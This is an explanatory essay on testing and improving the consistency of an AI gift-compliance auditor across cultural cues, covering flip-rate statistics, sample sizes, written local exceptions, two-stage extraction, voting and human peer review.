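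If a record gets "violation" 90% of the time with the placebo and 60% of the time with culture B, runs from the two conditions disagree 42% of the time. Jitter accounts for 33 points of that and the cue for the other 9, which is 0.3 squared. Averaged over all records, with *d* = *q*₁ − *q*₀, this splits again:

average of *d*² = (average of *d*)² + variance of *d*

The squared average is the threshold shift, which corresponds to level noise among human judges, and the variance corresponds to their pattern noise. This division also detects a case that comparing flip rates would miss, in which the placebo and the culture each flip 12 records but not the same 12.

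Reading the records may show why an auditor's decisions have shifted. If the gifts it excuses in culture B are all worth between 50 and 60 dollars, the auditor has started applying the limit loosely. If they include 300-dollar watches, it is granting exemptions that the rule does not contain.

### When the label ought to change

An auditor that calls every gift a violation, or one that ignores its instructions, would pass every test so far without flipping a verdict. An easy way to detect either problem under version A is to raise the limit from 50 to 100 dollars and check whether the 80-dollar gifts become compliant. Weng and colleagues' switch from a strict to a lenient policy served the same purpose.

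Version C needs a fuller check, because a label that never changes is also a failure there. Wang, Phan and colleagues (2025) built such a test for social groups in *Fairness through Difference Awareness*. They reviewed 37 sets of fairness questions for language models and found that 32 rewarded models for treating groups identically. Their own test has eight sets, each with 1,000 questions in which groups should get different answers and 1,000 in which they should get the same one. For the legal set, one of the researchers collected scenarios from American case law. For example, a model that ignores religion would miss that a shop with a headwear ban can refuse an applicant's baseball cap but may have to accommodate a hijab.

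They use two measures that can also be applied to an auditor. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that the lawyers pick 100 records whose labels should differ between two cities under version C, and another 100 whose labels should match under version A. In the version C group, the auditor gives the correct pair of different labels 60 times, the reverse pair 5 times and identical labels 35 times. In the version A group, it gives different labels 12 times.

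- Difference awareness is the share of warranted differences that the auditor finds: 60 out of 100, or 60%.
- Contextual awareness compares correct differences with unwarranted ones: 60 / (60 + 12), or 83%.

The 83% depends on the equal split between the groups. If only one in ten records needed different labels, 1,000 records would produce 60 correct differences and 108 unwarranted ones, and contextual awareness would fall to 36%. A company whose rules rarely mention local custom would probably see a figure closer to 36%.

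Among the 2024 models that Wang and colleagues tested, Gemma 2 9B and GPT-4o were almost perfect on older fairness tests but seldom scored above 75% on either of these measures. More capable models had better contextual awareness but no better difference awareness. Telling models to avoid bias made them overlook warranted differences in nearly every case, so a company that responds to bad results on version A by adding "treat all cultures identically" should rerun version C before treating the problem as fixed.

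If the label does not change, the auditor may not know the local custom, may not realize that the rule makes it relevant, or may know both and still give the standard answer. To rule out ignorance of the custom, the company can state it in the input, for example as a survey finding that 80-dollar hampers are usual in one city and unusual in the other. It can also ask the auditor whether local custom matters under the rule before asking for a label. *Do LLMs Really Lack Difference Awareness?* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) separated these two questions. Models that had seemed unaware of group differences often recognized them when asked directly, but giving a model the right answer to that question did not always improve its final decision. The company therefore needs to score both the auditor's answer about relevance and its label.

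### How many records?

For a paired comparison, the required number of records depends on δ, the smallest effect worth detecting, and on *s*, the share of records that flip in only one of the two conditions:

*N* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (*s* − δ²) / δ²

The constants give a 5% risk of a false alarm and an 80% chance of detecting a real effect. For an effect like culture B's, with δ at 9 points and *s* at 13%, about 120 records are enough. For one like culture A's, with δ at 3 points and *s* at 7%, the company needs about 600, so 200 records were too few to give a clear result. An unpaired design would need about 1,200 in each condition. That ratio is typical. *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation* (Kotawala, 2026) compared models on a public leaderboard and found that the unpaired formula required a median of 2.15 times as many questions. It also warns that several common sample-size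 calculators give about half the correct number if users adjust the unpaired figure for pairing by a familiar shortcut.

Whether a 3-point effect matters is a question for the company. Among 100,000 claims a year, it means 3,000 more changed labels.

Very small tests can show false differences or miss real ones. *A Reliability Assessment of LALM Audio Judges for Full-Duplex Voice Agents* (2026) compared AI and human judges on sets of at most eight recordings. Seven differences appeared significant using intervals that ignored the pairing of AI and human judgments, but only two were significant in an exact paired test. Some of the other five may have been real, since even five disagreements in the same direction are too few to reach significance in that test.

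Making many comparisons creates the opposite problem, false alarms. A company that tests thirty countries at the 5% level should expect one or two even if no cue has any effect. *LLMAdBench* (2026) pairs McNemar's test with the Holm procedure, which sets the strictest limit for the smallest p-value and relaxes it step by step for the rest. With thirty countries, the smallest p-value must be below 0.05/30, or about 0.0017. Culture B's leniency, with a p-value of 0.0009, would still be statistically significant.

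Translating records does not add independent cases. If the company has its 200 records in five languages, it has 1,000 texts but still only 200 gifts, and an odd record will probably be odd in all five. Miller recommends treating the versions of one item as a cluster when calculating the margin of error, which nearly doubled the margin on a set of mathematics problems in several languages. A cultural cue in Arabic should also be compared with a placebo in Arabic, and someone who reads both languages should confirm that the translation has not changed the facts.

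Once a test includes several rules, languages and wordings, separate pairwise comparisons become hard to manage. In *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, published by the US standards agency NIST, Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues (2026) recommend explicit statistical models that estimate the sources of variation together. *Judging the Judges* (2026), a study of bias in AI judges, used both such a model and McNemar's test, and the results closely matched.

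### Disputed answers

Under version B, which forbids "lavish" gifts, the lawyers will often disagree about an 80-dollar hamper. The company can still count flips, but these clearly show inconsistency only if it has chosen one worldwide meaning of "lavish". Flips on records where the lawyers agree are much stronger evidence of a fault.

If lawyers cannot label every record, they should label a random sample. Labeling only the records that flipped would save money, but the lawyers would miss the errors that all versions of the auditor share. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026) simulated a similar shortcut, in which people label only suspicious or borderline items, and found that some standard tests then gave too many false alarms.

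### A country is not a culture

Naming a country is the easiest cue to test, but a model's associations with the name can be inaccurate. In *Large language models underestimate and partly misrepresent cultural variation in everyday norms*, Eriksson, Vartanova and Strimling (2026) asked four models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, how acceptable people in 90 societies find 150 everyday scenarios, such as flirting or reading a newspaper in various places. They compared the answers with a survey of more than 25,000 people. On average, the models estimated the differences between societies at less than half their measured size, and for many scenarios they poorly predicted which societies were more tolerant. None of the four reproduced the surveyed difference between Algeria and Saudi Arabia, in English or in Arabic.

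An auditor might pass a test that gives it only a country's name, because the name conveys so little, and then fail when given a detailed account of local values. The developer should therefore test the adaptation it plans to use. Where customs differ by city, trade or religion, it should also test more than one description of the same country.

The condition without a cue is not neutral either. When Eriksson and colleagues left out the society's name, three of the four models gave answers closest to those they gave for the United States, and for the fourth, the United States was second closest. Under version B, a flip with the Kazakh cue may therefore be a move away from an American reading of "lavish", and counting it as an error would build that reading into the test. This is easier to see if the company adds the United States as another cue and compares the countries with each other as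 well as with the placebo. To find out whether the Kazakh version judges gifts as Kazakh compliance officers would, the company has to ask some of them to label the same records.

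## What makes an adapted auditor more consistent, and at what cost?

If a company's tests show that a description of local values makes its gift auditor excuse violations, the simplest remedy is to delete the description. This does no harm under version A, which sets a limit of 50 dollars. But under version C, which exempts customary local hospitality, the auditor may need some of the deleted information. A company that uses both rules needs its auditor to apply local knowledge only where a rule requires it. Researchers have tried several techniques that might help, but they developed most of them for other purposes, and none of the studies below tested its technique against a cultural cue, so their value here is partly a guess.

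### Fuller instructions

A model with vague instructions has to guess its task, and a small change in wording can change the guess. *Revisiting Prompt Sensitivity in Large Language Models for Text Classification* (Pecher, Spiegel and colleagues, 2026) argues that this explains much of the instability other researchers have reported. The paper compares ten versions of a bare prompt with ten versions of a prompt that states the task and lists the permitted labels. On multiple-choice questions, accuracy varied by 20–30% across the bare prompts and by only 2–3% across the fuller ones. The fuller prompts mainly improved consistency, as average accuracy rose by only 3%.

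The benefit was less dependable on classification tasks, which are closer to auditing. On one set of news articles, the fuller prompts often did worse than the bare ones. Adding two worked examples for each label helped more consistently than instructions alone. The models were small, with 3 to 13 billion parameters. Most companies already tell their auditor what the task is and which labels it may use, so they have probably had the largest gain. The 12 designs for labelling hate speech all included full definitions, but the labels still depended on the design.

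Nakamura, Tan and Yean (2026), in *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation*, estimated how much each part of a prompt contributes to agreement with human coders. They tested all 64 combinations of six prompt parts on seven open models, using texts from 14 political-science studies. Explicit classification rules raised agreement by about 3 percentage points, more than any other part. Giving the model a role added 1.3 points. If that holds for auditors, a company could cut "You are a compliance officer in Almaty" from its instructions and lose very little accuracy.

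A better rulebook can achieve more than this modest three-point gain. One of the 14 tasks was to decide whether Cold War advice to American leaders dealt mainly with an adversary's politics or with military matters. When the three researchers coded the texts themselves, their agreement was poor (Krippendorff's alpha of about 0.27), but it rose to 0.64 after one of them revised the instructions. Several recent models agreed with the humans nearly as well, while two weak models, Mistral 7B and Qwen2.5 7B, did worse with the longer instructions.

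Almost the only difference between the two sets of instructions is four worked examples, two for each label, which fits what Pecher and colleagues found. However, the coders were labelling the same texts for a second time, and one of them had written the revision, so some of the improvement may come from familiarity. Crowd workers, who had no such advantage, also disagreed with each other less when they used the new instructions. But their labels did not come significantly closer to the researchers' labels, so they became more consistent without clearly becoming more accurate.

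A company could use the same method on version B by adding a few examples of gifts that are and are not "lavish". But the examples will reflect the values of whoever chooses them. If head office picks a 90-dollar bottle of whisky as its example of a lavish gift, it has more or less set one price limit for every city. Nakamura and colleagues also warn that forcing every unclear text into one category can raise agreement while making the labels less valid.

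### Local exceptions in writing

Where a rule should work differently in one place, the company can write the difference down. Suppose it adds an exception for Nauryz, the spring festival, to version A: "In Kazakhstan, employees need not report gifts of up to 100 dollars that existing suppliers give them for Nauryz." Anyone can work out before the auditor runs that an 80-dollar Nauryz hamper is compliant, an unreported 120-dollar one is a violation, and a birthday present is outside the exception. A lawyer can compare the sentence with Kazakh law, an employee in Tallinn can ask why there is no equivalent for Christmas, and the company can count how many past claims the exception would have changed.

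None of this is possible with an instruction to "reflect local values". A reviewer cannot tell from those words whether the hamper passes, so no label can clearly follow or break the instruction. The only way to learn the instruction's effect is to run many records and look for a pattern, which may change when the company replaces the model. The written exception also makes testing easier, because every record outside its terms should keep its old label. If birthday presents start to pass, the auditor is applying the exception too broadly.

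One benchmark for children's safety uses local rules that outsiders can inspect. In *The Age of Curiosity Meets the Age of AI*, Arif, Borah and Mihalcea (2026) used a judge model to score how well chatbots answer questions from children aged 7 to 11. For China, India, Nigeria and Pakistan, they gave the judge written cultural rules based on sources such as UNICEF and the Cultural Atlas. In China, for instance, the judge should mark down an answer that names only parents as trusted adults, because grandparents often raise children there. In Pakistan, it should mark down an answer that sends the child to an American emergency number.

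The researchers compared each rule with universal child-safety requirements so that local adaptation would not override protection from harm. OpenAI's fixed limits on localization have a similar purpose. The rules apply to only one of the judge's six scores, cultural alignment, and safety has a separate score.

Some of the rules are debatable. For example, one rule for China is that the judge should consider how severe a parent's physical punishment is instead of treating any mention of hitting as shocking. A child-protection lawyer who objected could point to the exact line and ask for its removal. If the model were given only a general instruction to respect Chinese culture, it might apply the same standard and nobody would know.

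This benchmark scores advice, which has no single right answer. The published comparison between countries covers only the cultural score, so it does not show whether the country rules also changed how the judge assessed safety. A company that wrote local exceptions could check for a similar side effect by counting how many verdicts flip on records that the exceptions do not cover.

Somebody has to write the exceptions and keep them up to date. Exceptions also add length, and their position in the text can matter, since moving exceptions to the front of a safety policy changed up to 9% of labels beyond jitter. If thirty offices each add ten exceptions, the company may end up like the American nursing-home inspectors, who had more rules than they could apply. Some organizations will also prefer vague rules. A ministry that wants its auditor to go easier on one group of applicants may not want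 to write that down, because a court could read it.

### Separating the facts from the rule

An auditor can also work in two stages. In the first stage, a model reads the record and fills in a form with the value of the gift, the date, the giver, the occasion and whether the employee reported it. The instructions for this stage do not mention a country. In the second stage, the system applies the rule to the completed form. Version A needs no language model for this, because ordinary software can check whether 80 is more than 50. Local policy is used only in the second stage, as a table of limits or a list of exceptions.

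Under version A, there is then nothing for a cultural instruction to change. The second stage also doesn't need the employee's name or religion, and withholding them removes another way culture could affect the label. The first stage still reads these details, and it may read Arabic records less accurately than English ones, so the company should test whether the forms completed from each language are equally reliable.

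*OneShield* (DeLuca, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes a system IBM built to screen what people type into language models and what the models reply. Its detectors each look for one thing, such as personal data or abusive language, and run in parallel without access to each other's findings. A separate policy manager collects the findings and decides whether to allow, mask or block the text. It uses templates for particular laws, so the same phone number can be treated differently under European and Californian privacy law without any change to the detector that found it.

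The system has handled thousands of requests a day inside IBM since late 2023, so the design is practical. DeLuca and colleagues report the accuracy of individual detectors but no test of consistency across cultures. Errors in the first stage can also spread. On one set of contributions to an open-source project, their self-harm detector caught every real case, but roughly two-thirds of its flags were false alarms, which would pass on to every policy template. Some "facts" also involve values, because people in different countries disagree about what counts as abusive, and a detector applies one definition to all of them.

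*Judging by the Rules* (Xu, Arodi and colleagues, 2026) divides the work differently. Several countries require large companies to publish statements on how they deal with modern slavery in their supply chains. Legal experts turned the criteria of the Australian law into short "key rules", with examples of relevant and irrelevant sentences. A small model then checks a company's statement one sentence at a time against the rules for one criterion, and answers yes or no with its reasons. A human makes the final decision. The model finds the facts and applies the rule in one step, so only writing the rules and making the final decision are separate steps.

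The researchers trained the model on Australian statements, rewarding it for correct labels and for reasons that a second model judged faithful to the key rules. They then tested it on statements from two other countries. The table shows F1 scores averaged over the criteria.

| Model | Australia | United Kingdom | Canada |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o with examples | 0.617 | 0.573 | 0.614 |
| Same small model, trained without the second model's feedback | 0.559 | 0.560 | 0.589 |
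| Full system | 0.639 | 0.620 | 0.617 |

The full system lost only about two points abroad, which suggests that written rules transfer fairly well to documents from elsewhere. But this only tests transfer between jurisdictions. Nobody gave the model a cultural cue or ran the same statement through a British and a Canadian version, and quite different mistakes can produce similar averages. An F1 score of 0.64 also leaves many errors for a human to correct. The system's reasons should make that easier, since five volunteers preferred them to GPT-4o's in 200 of 270 comparisons. Xu and colleagues caution, however, that such reasons may not explain how a model reached its answer.

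Details that have no field on the form, such as the employee sharing the hamper with the whole office or trying to send it back, do not reach the second stage. This hardly matters for a closed rule. Under version B, however, those details may determine whether a gift is lavish or modest, and a language model will still have to weigh them in the second stage. Separation therefore helps most with the rules that were already least exposed to local values.

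### Repeating and voting

If an auditor's labels flip at random, the company can run each record several times and take the most common label. Suppose a record gets "violation" with probability *p* on each run and the runs are independent. The chance that at least three of five runs say "violation" is

10*p*³(1 − *p*)² + 5*p*⁴(1 − *p*) + *p*⁵

When *p* is 0.8, this comes to 94%. The table applies the formula to one invented record under three sets of instructions. The last two columns use the same calculation as jitter.

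| Instructions | "Violation" in a single run | "Violation" after a vote of five | Two single runs disagree | Two votes disagree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No cultural cue | 80% | 94% | 32% | 11% |
| Mild cue | 60% | 68% | 48% | 43% |
| Strong cue | 30% | 16% | 42% | 27% |

Without a cue, voting cuts random disagreement from 32% to 11%. It doesn't remove the threshold shift, because all five runs have the same instructions and lean the same way. Voting makes the shift worse in this example, where the strong cue lowers the chance of "violation" by 50 percentage points in a single run and by 78 points after a vote. With enough votes, every record on which the cue pushes *p* from above one half to below it will change its label almost every time. If *p* stays on the same side of one half, voting hides the cue's effect, which benefits that employee but may mislead a company trying to measure the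 shift.

A vote among different models could do better, because their errors may differ. Nakamura and colleagues found that the majority vote of their 13 models agreed with individual human coders better than the average model did, by 0.07 on Krippendorff's alpha. Pooling the three humans' labels had a similar effect, 0.08. But a vote that beats the average model may not beat the best one. In the accounting study by Akasukpe and colleagues, a vote of three models did worse than the best of the three. And if most models respond to the word "Kazakhstan" with the same stereotype, or to its absence with the same American assumptions, a vote will repeat the shared error.

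Votes may be more useful for finding doubtful records than for deciding them. In the political-science tasks, two randomly chosen models disagreed about 8% of the time on texts where the three humans were unanimous and about 25% of the time where the humans were split. Label changes between repeated runs of one model are a less dependable signal. Over ten runs at temperature 1, GPT-OSS-20B changed its label at least once on 41% of the texts that divided the humans and 11% of the others. Gemma 3 27B did so on only 2% and 1%, so a company that relied on its label changes would have missed nearly all the difficult texts.

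Five runs cost about five times as much as one. They can also produce five different sets of reasons, and an agency under a duty like the one in Westar would have to decide which set to give.

### Human review

The best evidence that review can make officials more consistent comes from restaurant inspections in King County, the area around Seattle. Health codes contain many open standards. *Does peer review work?*, by the Stanford law professor Daniel Ho, mentions a requirement for "adequate spacing" between foods. Ho and Becky Elias, who managed the county's food programme, randomly assigned half of the inspectors to four months of peer review. One day a week, these inspectors visited restaurants in pairs, scored violations independently and then compared results.

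Ho and Elias (2019) report in *Making Street-Level Bureaucracy Work* that pairs of inspectors cited major items differently in 60% of inspections. They had seen the same kitchen at the same time and agreed about the food risks, so they differed in how they applied the code. In response, the county wrote standards for common violations that inspectors scored inconsistently and trained staff to use them. Peer review raised the number of violations inspectors detected by 17–19% and made inspectors more consistent with each other. According to *Stanford Lawyer*, the gap between inspectors narrowed because the increase came from those who had previously been reluctant to cite violations.

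Because the assignment was random, peer review very probably caused the improvement. The paired visits, discussions and new standards were introduced together, so it is harder to tell which of them was responsible. Substantial differences between inspectors also remained. When the county later introduced public restaurant ratings, it ranked each restaurant against others in the same postal area, partly because one inspector tends to cover one area. This adjusts the ratings for a strict inspector but doesn't make the inspector less strict. A company could similarly compare employees only with others in the same office, but that would do little for an employee who has just received a "violation".

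Results elsewhere have been weaker. *Improving Scientific Judgments in Law and Government* (Ho and Ouellette, 2020) reports a randomized trial of peer review at the American patent office. Examiners searched the scientific literature more and initially granted fewer applications, but the effects were much smaller, and the costs much higher, than earlier writers had suggested.

Local reviewers may also share an adapted auditor's bias, just as Chung suspected that accounting enforcers share the culture of the people they check. Peer review in King County brought lenient inspectors closer to their stricter colleagues, but this requires that some colleagues be stricter. If everyone in the Almaty office is as lenient as the Kazakh auditor, they will approve its labels. The King County trial cannot settle whether local reviewers share such a bias, because all the inspectors worked for one department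 in one place.

But local people seldom agree so completely. In the child-safety study, three annotators from each country used that country's written guidelines to compare the same 50 pairs of chatbot answers, either choosing the better answer or calling a tie. Agreement was about 60% in China and Pakistan, 48% in India and 33% in Nigeria, which is what random choices among three options would produce. One Nigerian annotator preferred the specially trained model in 6% of the pairs, while the other two preferred it in about 60%. So a panel of reviewers in Almaty would probably include someone who objected to the auditor's leniency, but a majority vote would discard the objection.

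It seems better to give local and outside reviewers different jobs. People in Almaty are the obvious ones to ask whether suppliers there customarily give 80-dollar hampers, but a reviewer in Tallinn can judge just as well whether the rule makes that custom relevant. Pairs of reviewers from two offices could label the same records without knowing which version of the auditor had handled them. Like the inspectors in King County, they should write down their own answers before comparing them, and before they see the model's label, since it is easy to go along with an answer already on the screen.

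No company can afford to have people review every claim, so it should send them the records on which the auditor's runs disagree and, as in testing, some records picked at random. The random records are needed because a strongly biased auditor may excuse the same violation in all five runs.
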